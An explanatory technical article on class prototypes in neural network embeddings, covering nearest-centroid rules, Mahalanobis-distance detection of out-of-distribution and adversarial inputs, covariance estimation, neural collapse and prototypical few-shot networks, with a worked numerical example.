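# Class prototypes in neural network embedding spaces and their use in robustness defences

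## Embeddings, class prototypes and inputs that drift

A class prototype is a point that represents a class of inputs inside a neural network. A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and lorries has one prototype for each class, usually the average of the internal signals that the photographs of that class produce. Researchers first used prototypes as a simple way to classify inputs, and now also use them to defend networks. If an input's internal signals are far from every prototype, the input may be damaged, of a kind absent from the training data, or made by an attacker.

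A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. The activations of one chosen layer, listed in order, are the input's *embedding*, which is a point in the embedding space. The chosen layer is usually the last one before the class scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) writes a classifier as an encoder followed by a linear head. The encoder $h$ turns the input $x$ into an embedding $h(x)$ of $D$ numbers, and the head turns the embedding into one score per class, $Wh(x)+b$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Almost all of the computation happens in the encoder. In ResNet-18, a common image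 network, the head receives only 512 numbers per image.

The prototype of class $c$ is the mean embedding of its $N_c$ training examples:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i)$$

The nearest-prototype rule assigns an input to the class whose prototype lies closest to its embedding. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) states the rule more generally, for any finite set of labelled points and any measure of dissimilarity, so the points can be learned in training rather than computed as averages.

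### Nearest centroids and learning vector quantization

The rule is older than deep networks. In text retrieval it is called Rocchio classification, and Stanford NLP's *Rocchio classification* is a standard account. Each document becomes a vector of word weights, the centroid of a class is the mean of its documents' vectors, and a new document goes to the class with the closest centroid. The boundary between two classes is the set of points equally far from their centroids, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Training is fast because the time it takes grows only linearly with the size of the collection.

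The nearest-mean rule assumes that classes are roughly spherical and have similar radii. If documents about the UK are more scattered than documents about Kenya, the rule will assign a document just on the Kenyan side of the boundary to Kenya even if it fits the UK better. The rule does worse when a class has two separate clusters. Burma changed its name to Myanmar in 1989, so documents from before and after the change may sit far apart, with their mean in a gap that contains few or no documents. When the data suit the rule, it can do very well. *Semi-Supervised Methods to Predict Patient Survival from Gene Expression Data* recounts a test on 88 patients with four types of childhood tumour, in which a variant that shrinks each class mean towards the overall mean correctly classified all 63 training samples and all 25 test samples.

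Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s, moves the prototypes during training. Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992), in *LVQ_PAK*, the manual for their software, give the basic procedure. Each class receives several prototypes. For every training input $x$ the algorithm finds the nearest prototype $m$ and updates it alone:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha(x-m)\ \text{ if the classes agree,} \qquad m \leftarrow m - \alpha(x-m)\ \text{ if they differ}$$

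Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, preferably below 0.1 at the start. A correct match moves the prototype towards the input, and a wrong match moves it away. The aim is to place the class borders correctly, and the resulting prototypes need not be averages. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, nevertheless describe them as typical vectors and contrast them with the support vectors of a support vector machine, which are the extreme cases close to the border.

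Both methods originally measured distance between inputs or between hand-made features. This works badly for images because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value without changing the content. Khan and colleagues explain that the common remedy is to train a deep encoder and apply the nearest-prototype rule to its embeddings. Prototypical networks, which learn new classes from a handful of examples, work this way.

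### Part prototypes

In another line of work, prototypes represent pieces of images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier called ProtoPNet, which has prototypes for parts such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its convolutional layers turn each picture into a seven-by-seven grid of vectors, and each prototype is the size of one cell in that grid. There are ten prototypes per class, so a model of 200 bird species has 2,000. Training adjusts the prototypes, then replaces each with the nearest cell from a training image of its class, so a user can look at the corresponding patch. To classify a new bird, the network finds the best match for each prototype in the picture and adds up the weighted similarities.

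A class mean summarises whole images and usually coincides with none of them, whereas a part prototype is a fragment of one image. Part prototypes are meant to explain decisions, but Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that they tend to settle on redundant parts. They obtained more distinct prototypes by clustering the features of large pretrained vision models. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, although the network still named the species correctly. Closeness in embedding space depends on the encoder and need not correspond to any likeness a person would recognise, which is also true of closeness to a class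 mean.

### What makes an embedding drift

Drift is the movement of an input's embedding away from where clean examples of its class lie. Its three main causes are deliberate manipulation, accidental corruption, and inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that someone designs specifically to make a system err. Most research allows the attacker only small changes, so the altered input $x'$ must satisfy $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ measures its difference from the original input $x$ and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under the most common measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. Digital images usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the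 attacker change each value by at most 8. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) treats this as the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In the definition Jung and Szyller use, a white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, parameters, loss function and gradients, as well as the defence mechanism. For a prototype defence, that includes the prototypes and the threshold. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should assume the attacker has full knowledge, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret.

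Researchers report the results of attacks using two measures that are easy to confuse. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the network to misclassify. If a network classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%.

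Blur, sensor noise and compression can shift an embedding without an adversary. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, measures resistance to such corruption by averaging accuracy over many types and severities, while an adversarial test looks for the worst change within the budget. The problem also arises in brain recordings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), distance to the class means was better than scores from the network's predictions at detecting recordings with shuffled channels or an altered sampling rate. What counts as corruption depends on the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained part-prototype networks on a set in which half of the bird species appeared only as heavily compressed JPEG files. When they tested the networks on uncompressed pictures of those species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two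 versions look almost the same to a person.

The remaining cause is an out-of-distribution input, a kind of input that the training data did not contain. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) addresses one example, in which a plankton classifier at sea will come across organisms outside its list of species. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sort such inputs into near, mid and far groups by their similarity to the training images. An input's group therefore depends on the training set. Photographs of house numbers count as mid for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and as far for one trained on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

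A detector for drifted inputs computes a score, such as closeness to the nearest prototype, and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, count normal inputs as positives, as does most of the field. The true-positive rate is then the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of abnormal inputs that it accepts. To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs are accepted and report the false-positive rate, where lower is better. A detector that accepts 90 of 1,000 abnormal images at that threshold has a false-positive rate of 9%. Some papers instead report the true-negative rate, the share of abnormal inputs rejected, which here is 91%. The area under the receiver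 operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The 95% convention is generous to the detector. A service that handles a million legitimate images a day would turn away 50,000 of them.

### Why a prototype can serve as an anchor

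Part of the appeal is economy. A detector can also compare each new input with stored training examples, but *ReMaD* (2026), a method for adapting classifiers to new conditions, avoids this because it becomes expensive for large datasets. With 512-number embeddings, the ten prototypes of CIFAR-10 take up 5,120 numbers, and the embeddings of its 50,000 training images take up 25.6 million. Prototypes also require no retraining. Lee and colleagues compute theirs from a network that somebody has already trained, and to add a class they average the embeddings of its examples and update their estimate of the spread. (Their detector measures distance relative to that spread, as a Mahalanobis distance.)

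People can also inspect prototypes to some extent. Khan and colleagues regard nearest-prototype decisions as interpretable if the prototypes themselves are. A mean of embeddings cannot be viewed as a picture, so in practice people inspect prototypes by looking up the training examples closest to each one or checking which classes have nearly identical means.

The most important reason is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first of two classes a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 102 and 100. If the head has no bias terms and an unusual input produces an embedding in the same direction as a normal one but ten times as long, scores of 2 and 0 become 20 and 0. The probability then rises above 99.9999%, even though the input is unlike anything in the training data.

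Distance to a prototype retains the missing information, as its expansion shows:

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\mu_c^\top h + \|\mu_c\|^2$$

The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it does not affect which prototype is nearest. The remaining terms are linear in $h$, exactly like the scores of an ordinary head. Used only as a classifier, the nearest-prototype rule therefore also only ranks the known classes against each other. The advantage over an ordinary head comes from keeping the distance itself and checking whether it is small enough.

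Whether that helps depends on where drifted embeddings end up. *ReMaD* states one half of the assumption, that training gathers the examples of each class into a cluster around their mean. A normal input should therefore lie close to at least one class mean, as the detection paper *MahaVar* (2026) states. Networks satisfy this to different degrees, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that prototype-based scores perform better as the clusters tighten.

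The other half of the idea is that abnormal inputs land outside the clusters. Bendale and Boult (2015) made this case early for deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. They looked for a layer in which unknown and adversarial images would both be outliers. They used the class scores before softmax as their embedding and averaged them over the correctly classified training images of each class. They reasoned that an attacker who raises the score of one class will seldom also reproduce the pattern of scores that real members of that class show across the other 999 ImageNet classes. Their method rejected a photograph of a hammerhead shark that had been altered slightly to make the network classify it as a scuba diver. They conceded that it would miss a hammerhead disguised as a great white shark, because the two classes have similar patterns. They left adversarial images out of their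 experiments because the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose.

To change the label under the nearest-prototype rule, an attack must move the embedding across the boundary between two prototypes. At the boundary, the embedding's distance from each prototype is at least half the distance between them, which stands out if the clusters are tight. But the attacker can push the embedding further, into the middle of the wrong cluster, where its distance from the nearest prototype looks normal. A small perturbation budget does not rule this out because, as Khan and colleagues point out, an unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small change in the input into an arbitrarily large change in the embedding. Detection with prototypes therefore depends on more than clustering. It also requires that inputs pushed into the wrong class remain measurably further from the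 prototypes than clean inputs, even when the attacker knows where the prototypes are.

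## Computing prototypes from activations and checking them

An input may look near to or far from its class depending on where the class's prototype lies and how distance is measured, both of which follow from choices made while computing the prototypes. The usual order is to choose a layer, pool its output over positions, decide whether to scale embeddings to unit length, average the embeddings in each class, estimate the spread around the averages, and store the result.

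### From activations to stored prototypes

Most people take activations from the last layer before the class scores, because the clusters are tightest there. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. Embeddings in the last hidden layer gathered around their class means first and most tightly, and those in the first layer did so least. However, a layer that clusters images tightly by class tends to discard information that isn't needed to tell the classes apart. Some of that information may reveal an abnormal input, so the detector of Lee and colleagues can also use earlier layers.

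Many layers produce more than one vector per input. A convolutional layer produces one for each position in a grid, and a language model produces one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Pooling reduces these to a single vector, usually by averaging. Without pooling, a seven-by-seven grid of 512-number vectors has 25,088 numbers, and their covariance matrix has more than 300 million distinct entries. Averaging also makes the embedding less sensitive to where an object is in the image. However, it weakens the effect of small anomalies, since an unusual patch that fills one cell of the grid contributes only a forty-ninth of the average. For language models that read from left to right, a common alternative is to use the final token's vector, the only one that can depend on the whole text.

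The next choice is whether to divide each embedding by its length. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length one is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it depends only on direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, give a reason to do this. An ordinary head compares an embedding with its weights by inner products, so the embeddings of a class tend to spread out along a ray from the origin, and can differ greatly in length while pointing the same way. Scaling removes that variation, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis detector that relies on this scaling. But scaling also hides unusual lengths, which can themselves be a warning.

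The simplest step is averaging, which gives the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples of the class. The network should run as it will in use, without random image augmentation or dropout, which silences random units during training. Leaving out misclassified images, as Bendale and Boult did, keeps gross errors out of the mean but makes the class look more tightly clustered than it is.

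The pooled covariance describes how embeddings scatter around their class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

Here $N$ is the total number of examples across all classes. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries show which units vary together. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against confusing this matrix with the covariance of the whole dataset, which measures deviations from one overall mean and so also includes the gaps between classes.

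The class means and covariance matrix take little storage. With 512-dimensional embeddings, each mean takes 512 numbers and the covariance matrix, which is symmetric, takes 131,328. Storing the number of examples $n$ in each class as well allows the means to be updated without revisiting old examples, since a new embedding $h$ changes the class mean $\mu_c$ by $(h-\mu_c)/(n+1)$. However, retraining the encoder changes every embedding and makes all stored prototypes obsolete.

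### A worked example with three distances

Suppose a network produces embeddings of only two numbers. Class A has the embeddings (4,1), (5,0), (6,1) and (5,2), with mean (5,1). Class B has (0,4), (1,6), (2,4) and (1,2), with mean (1,4). The two means are 5 apart. Class A varies equally in both coordinates, with a variance of 0.5 in each. Class B has a variance of 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. Averaged over the eight points, the pooled covariance is

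$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance of the whole dataset would give a first variance of 4.5, nine times as large, because it includes the gap between the classes.

A new input now arrives with the embedding $h=(2.5, 1.5)$. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

$$d_M^2(h,\mu_c) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

With a diagonal covariance, this means dividing each squared difference by the variance of its coordinate. For class A the differences are −2.5 and 0.5, which gives 6.25/0.5 + 0.25/1.25 = 12.7. For class B they are 1.5 and −2.5, which gives 2.25/0.5 + 6.25/1.25 = 9.5.

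| Measure | To A | To B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 6.5 | 8.5 | A |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 12.7 | 9.5 | B |
| Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | 0.94 | 0.71 | A |

The measures disagree because the point differs from A mostly in the first coordinate, where examples of either class rarely fall far from their class mean. Its largest difference from B is in the second coordinate, where examples vary more. B would be about five times as probable as A if both classes were Gaussian, were equally frequent and shared this covariance, but eight examples are too few to establish any of these conditions.

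The point is far from both classes, which is more useful to a detector than which class is nearer. None of the eight training embeddings has a squared Mahalanobis distance above 3.2 from its class mean. A detector that accepts squared distances up to 5, for example, would accept all eight and reject the new input.

### How many examples the estimates need

A prototype is an estimate, and its error has a simple form. Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be independent embeddings from a class with true mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and let $\hat\mu$ be their average. Then

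$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\mu-\mu\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[(h_i-\mu)^\top(h_j-\mu)\big] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_c)}{n}$$

The terms with $i\neq j$ vanish because the deviations are independent and average to zero. Each of the other $n$ terms is the expected squared distance of one example from the true mean, which equals the trace of $\Sigma_c$, the sum of the variances. The expected squared error of the mean is this trace divided by $n$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many examples. If the variances found for the two classes were the true ones, the mean of four examples from class B would have an expected squared error of 2.5/4, about 0.63, and a typical error of 0.8. For class A, the typical error would be 0.5. Neither error matters much when the prototypes are 5 apart.

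Unequal spread also biases the decision against the more scattered class. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) compares an input's squared distances to the estimated means of the wrong class $j$ and the right class $i$. With $m$ examples per class, the first distance exceeds the second by an expected margin of $d_{ij}^2+(v_j-v_i)/m$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the true means and $v_i$ is the trace of class $i$'s covariance. The bias comes from the last term, which shrinks as $m$ grows. In the running example, the expected margin with one example per class is 26.5 for inputs from A and 23.5 for inputs from B. With four examples per class, the margins are nearly equal, at 25.4 and 24.6.

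Estimating the covariance takes far more data than estimating the means. Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance, which exists only if the examples vary in every direction. The deviations of $n$ examples from their own mean add up to zero, so they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. With only (4,1) and (6,1) from class A, the variance of the second coordinate would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

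Pooling is partly a response to this problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that sharing one matrix multiplies the number of samples used to estimate it by the number of classes, and *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the same reason for sharing. Even so, 50 examples from each of ten classes cover at most 490 directions, too few to invert the matrix for 512-number embeddings. Slightly more examples would make the matrix mathematically invertible, but it would badly underestimate the smallest variances, and inverting it would greatly inflate the distances.

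Adding training images does not always make a class's covariance matrix invertible. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each. At the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer, depending on the dataset, were silent for every training image of an average class. A silent unit has zero variance, so a covariance matrix for that class alone has no inverse. Most of these units were active for other classes, so pooling across classes gives them nonzero variance. Units silent for every class must still be removed or given a small artificial variance.

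Shrinkage supplies such a variance by mixing the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $D$ is the number of coordinates and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A positive $\lambda$ moves large variances down towards the average and small ones up, so the inverse exists. At $\lambda=1$ every direction has the same variance, so the classes rank as they would by Euclidean distance. In the running example, the choice switches from B to A once $\lambda$ passes 0.53. One can estimate a good value from the data with a formula or compare values on held-out examples.

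The right amount of shrinkage depends on the purpose. Kamoi and Kobayashi divided the embedding space of a CIFAR-10 network into the nine directions of greatest variance and the remaining 503. A classifier using only the nine reached an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But the 503 were better for detecting photographs of house numbers, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.1% over the 503 and 88.1% over the nine. Plain Euclidean distance reached 89.3%. Shrinkage affects the low-variance directions most, so an amount that does not harm classification may make a detector considerably worse.

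Kamoi and Kobayashi also doubt that all classes have the same covariance matrix. If classes spread along rays in different directions, their covariances cannot be equal. The pooled matrix is best understood as a compromise that makes estimation possible, rather than a description of any one class. With enough examples, one could estimate a separate matrix for each class, but bare Mahalanobis distances would then favour widely scattered classes. To correct this, the comparison would have to add each matrix's log-determinant, as the full Gaussian likelihood does.

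### Mislabelled and corrupted examples

The error formula assumes that every example is labelled with its true class. Suppose someone adds a fifth embedding to class A, the point (1,4), which is really a typical member of B. A's mean moves from (5,1) to (4.2, 1.6), a distance of 1.0. In general, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples has an average displacement of length $R$ from the true mean, the estimate moves by $\varepsilon R$, which here is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. Unlike sampling error, this shift does not shrink as the dataset grows.

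That single wrong label distorts the covariance more, because the covariance depends on squared deviations. The pooled variance of the first coordinate rises from 0.5 to 1.87. This shrinks the distances, so a detector with a fixed threshold accepts inputs it would have rejected.

One remedy is to take the median of each coordinate. For the five points, the sorted first coordinates are 1, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the sorted second coordinates are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the median stays at (5,1). The method works less well in hundreds of dimensions, because corrupt examples can shift each coordinate's median slightly, and the small shifts add up to a long distance.

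Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested robust means on activations of three language models with three to seven billion parameters. For each of six behaviours, such as seeking power, they averaged the activations of answers that show the behaviour and of answers that do not. These averages are class prototypes, but here they were used for steering, which makes a behaviour more likely by adding the difference between the two means to a model's activations. They used 800 pairs of answers for each behaviour and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs.

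Steering mostly still worked when 10% to 20% of the data was corrupted. Beyond that, the outcome depended on the kind of corruption. Replacing answers with random characters shortened the difference between the class means but barely changed its direction. Swapping the labels within pairs also mainly shortened it, because if a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong in both classes, each mean moves towards the other and their difference becomes $(1-2p)$ times the original. At 40%, only a fifth of the length is left, but the direction and the midpoint are unchanged. A two-class nearest-prototype classifier would therefore keep the same boundary, but any threshold on distance would be wrong.

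The most damaging corruption inserted examples of a different behaviour. This rotated the steering direction and often also made the inserted behaviour more likely. A robust estimator by Lee and Valiant repaired much of the damage. It uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside that part less weight the further out they lie, and averages again. Its results were indistinguishable from those on clean data with up to 30% random text, and close to them with swapped labels. On clean datasets, the estimator had almost no effect.

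But the estimator sometimes failed when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one. When examples of power-seeking contaminated those of wealth-seeking, it treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the result closer to the contamination. The other estimators that Anderson and colleagues tried, including the median of means and coordinate-wise pruning, mostly did no better than the ordinary mean. They suspect that the activations are not Gaussian enough and that there are too few examples for so many dimensions, although ten times as much data did not remove the effects of corruption. A robust mean is therefore a sensible precaution against stray errors, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can choose plausible training examples, and labels near the border between similar classes still need checking.

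### When one mean is enough

A clean, well-estimated mean can still be a poor prototype if the class does not form a single compact cluster. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary training tends to produce one compact cluster per class. They trained three types of image network on seven datasets, long past the point where the networks stopped making errors on the training images. Most runs lasted 350 passes through the data.

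Four changes occurred together, and are known as neural collapse. The embeddings of each class shrank onto their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths, and the angles between them became equal and as large as possible. With ten classes, this angle is about 96 degrees. The head's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as the class's mean. The network's decisions came to agree with the nearest-prototype rule. This last change follows from the others. When all the means have the same length, the nearest mean is the one with the largest inner product with the embedding, and a head whose weights are proportional to the means computes those inner products.

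Researchers track the first change with a ratio of within-class to between-class spread, but the formulas differ. Hui and colleagues divide the average squared distance of embeddings from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For the running example this is 1.75/6.25, or 0.28. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) works with a measure for pairs of classes that is easier to analyse. In the notation of Luthra and colleagues it is

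$$V_{ij} = \frac{v_i+v_j}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

which gives 3.5/25, or 0.14. Papyan and colleagues compare the two kinds of spread direction by direction, and their formula gives 0.06 for the same eight points. A figure from one paper therefore says little about a figure from another unless the formulas match.

Luthra and colleagues argue that even $V_{ij}$ includes variance that doesn't affect classification, because movement at right angles to the line between two means cannot change which of them is nearer. They therefore use only the variance along that line, divided by the squared distance between the means. In the running example this ratio is 0.02 for class A and 0.042 for class B. An input is misclassified only if it lies more than halfway towards the other mean, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of that is at most four times the ratio. If the means are exact, at most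 8% of inputs from A and 17% of those from B can be misclassified, whatever the shape of the distributions. In image networks trained without labels, Luthra and colleagues found that the spread along these lines became small while the total spread stayed large. In such a network, one mean per class may classify inputs well even though normal inputs lie far from their class mean.

The degree of collapse depends heavily on the task. Using the formula of Papyan and colleagues, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that the ratio on CIFAR-10 training images fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end. By then, the network's prediction differed from that of the nearest-prototype rule on fewer than one training image in a thousand. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report the ratio of a class's typical spread to the length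 of its mean. It was 0.00075 for handwritten digits and 0.33 for ImageNet, where classes with low accuracy were also more scattered. They attribute the remaining spread to the difficulty of the task and to common practices such as data augmentation and early stopping. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps on two image and two text datasets.

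Nearly all of these figures describe training examples. Hui and colleagues repeated the measurement on test images for five datasets, and the embeddings did not collapse in any of them. With more training data, the spread of the test embeddings fell while that of the training embeddings rose, so a tight training cluster does not guarantee a tight test cluster.

Part of the gap arises because the prototypes are averages that include the examples being measured. In the running example, the point (1,2) has a squared distance of 4 from B's mean. If that point is left out, the mean of the other three is (1, 4.67) and the squared distance rises to 7.1. A detection threshold set from the examples that produced the prototypes will therefore be too tight and reject more normal inputs than intended.

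The most direct check is to classify held-out examples by their nearest prototype and compare the accuracy with that of the network's own head. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats separability by the nearest class centre as a weaker property than collapse, one that a network can have while its clusters are still wide. A spread ratio cannot replace the check, as *CÆNL* (2026) points out, because a single number for compactness does not show whether the head and the nearest-prototype rule make the same decisions.

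Prototypes that reproduce the head's decisions also reproduce its errors, so high agreement with the head does not imply high accuracy. Papyan and colleagues found that disagreement on test images tended towards zero as training went on, but their ResNet for ImageNet classified only 64% of test images correctly. Accuracy can also vary widely between classes, so it helps to check each class separately. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues cite an ImageNet network with 100% accuracy on its best class and 16% on its worst. If the rule does much worse than the head on a particular class, that class probably has an unusual shape or several clusters.

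### Several prototypes per class

Suppose class A had a second group of four examples centred on (−3,7), perhaps photographs of the same objects at night. The mean of both groups would be (1,4), which is also B's prototype. More data would not correct this, but giving A two prototypes, at (5,1) and (−3,7), would.

K-means clustering within each class is the usual way to find several prototypes per class. It starts with $R$ centres, assigns every example to the nearest, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until little changes. An input then receives the class of the nearest centre across all classes. Using more centres leaves fewer examples for each, so their estimates can be noisier. Another drawback for a detector is that each additional prototype adds a region in which it accepts inputs. The number of prototypes should be chosen using held-out data.

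Clustering after training can only find groups that the embedding still separates. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. If each group's embeddings collapsed to a single point, even on new images, no classifier using them could get more than 20% right on the original ten classes. Someone who wants several prototypes per class may therefore have to preserve variation within each class during training.

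*MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses class prototypes in a detector that distinguishes human writing from text by language models. Each class mixes restaurant reviews, scientific prose and much else. A language encoder with 125 million parameters produces one vector per token, and the method averages these vectors and scales the result to unit length. Each class has eight prototypes, which start at K-means centres and are then trained along with the encoder.

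The central idea is to separate what a class has in common from what distinguishes its members. In every training batch, the method averages the embeddings $z$ of a class and scales the average to unit length, which gives a direction $h_c$, the class's hub. It then subtracts from each embedding the part that lies along the hub:

$$z^{\perp} = z - (z^\top h_c)\,h_c$$

If the hub is (1, 0) and an embedding is (0.8, 0.6), the residual is (0, 0.6). The method removes the hub direction from the prototypes in the same way and scales the remainder to unit length.

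Training combines three objectives. The first pulls each prototype towards the hub of its own class and away from the other hub. The second pulls each text towards the prototypes of its class, mostly those it already resembles. The third turns each prototype's residual away from the residuals of the other prototypes and towards the average residual of the texts in its class, with more weight given to texts close to that prototype. The prototypes thus share a class direction but specialise in different kinds of text. To classify a text, the detector subtracts the text's highest similarity to any machine prototype from its highest similarity to any human prototype and compares the difference with a threshold.

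Han and colleagues report average recall, the mean of the shares of human and machine texts that the detector identifies correctly. On a benchmark that mixes ten sources of text and 27 generating models, one prototype per class scored 94.50%, two scored 95.03%, eight scored 95.14% and 32 scored 94.36%. The placement of the prototypes affected the score about as much as their number. Eight prototypes with random starting points scored 94.50%, the same as one, and eight without the residual objective scored 94.78%. These differences are small, and the benefit of using several prototypes on this benchmark is well under one percentage point.

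The specialisation is easier to see. Of the test texts nearest to one human prototype, 93% were Yelp reviews, and 75% of those nearest to one machine prototype came from a collection of scientific writing. But prototypes cover only the kinds of text in the training data. When Han and colleagues left a collection of short stories out of that data and then tested the detector on it, the detector recognised only 14% of the human-written texts.

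## Training an embedding for few-shot classification

An ordinary classifier learns a fixed list of classes, and its class means are a by-product. Few-shot training instead shapes the encoder so that the mean embedding of a few examples is a good prototype for their class, even if that class never appeared in training. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced the best-known method, the prototypical network, in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*.

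### One training episode

A few-shot task gives the classifier a small *support set* of labelled examples and a *query set* of other inputs from the same classes to label. The number of classes is the "way" and the number of support examples per class is the "shot". A 5-way 1-shot task has five classes with one labelled example each, so random guessing gets 20% of the queries right on average.

A prototypical network trains on a long series of such tasks, called episodes. Each episode picks some of the training classes at random, then draws a few support examples and some separate queries from each. The encoder embeds the support examples, and the mean embedding of each class's examples becomes its prototype $\mu_c$. (The paper's pseudocode divides the sum by the number of classes instead of the number of examples, which is a slip.) The encoder then embeds each query $x$, and a softmax over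 negative squared distances gives the class probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|h(x)-\mu_c\|^2)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-\|h(x)-\mu_k\|^2)}$$

The loss is $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the correct class $y$, averaged over the queries. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss, and the next episode uses a new sample of classes. Training computes new prototypes in each episode and then discards them, so they are not parameters of the network. After training, the encoder stays fixed, and adding a class only requires averaging the embeddings of its examples.

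In the running example, the new input at (2.5, 1.5) has squared distances of 6.5 to A and 8.5 to B, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. The loss is 0.13 if the input belongs to A and 2.13 if it belongs to B.

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to the embeddings. For a query with embedding $h$ and label $y$, a gradient step would move each prototype in the direction

$$2\,\big(\mathbb{1}[c=y]-p(c\mid x)\big)\,(h-\mu_c)$$

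where the indicator is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The correct prototype moves towards the query and the wrong ones move away, most strongly when the network is most wrong. This resembles Kohonen's rule for learning vector quantization, except that every prototype moves and the movement comes from changes to the encoder. The query itself moves in the direction $2(\mu_y-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\mu_k)$, which does not depend on where the query is except through the probabilities. A query that has already passed its own prototype can therefore be pushed further out. What draws a class together is the movement of the prototypes, and of the support examples behind them, towards the queries.

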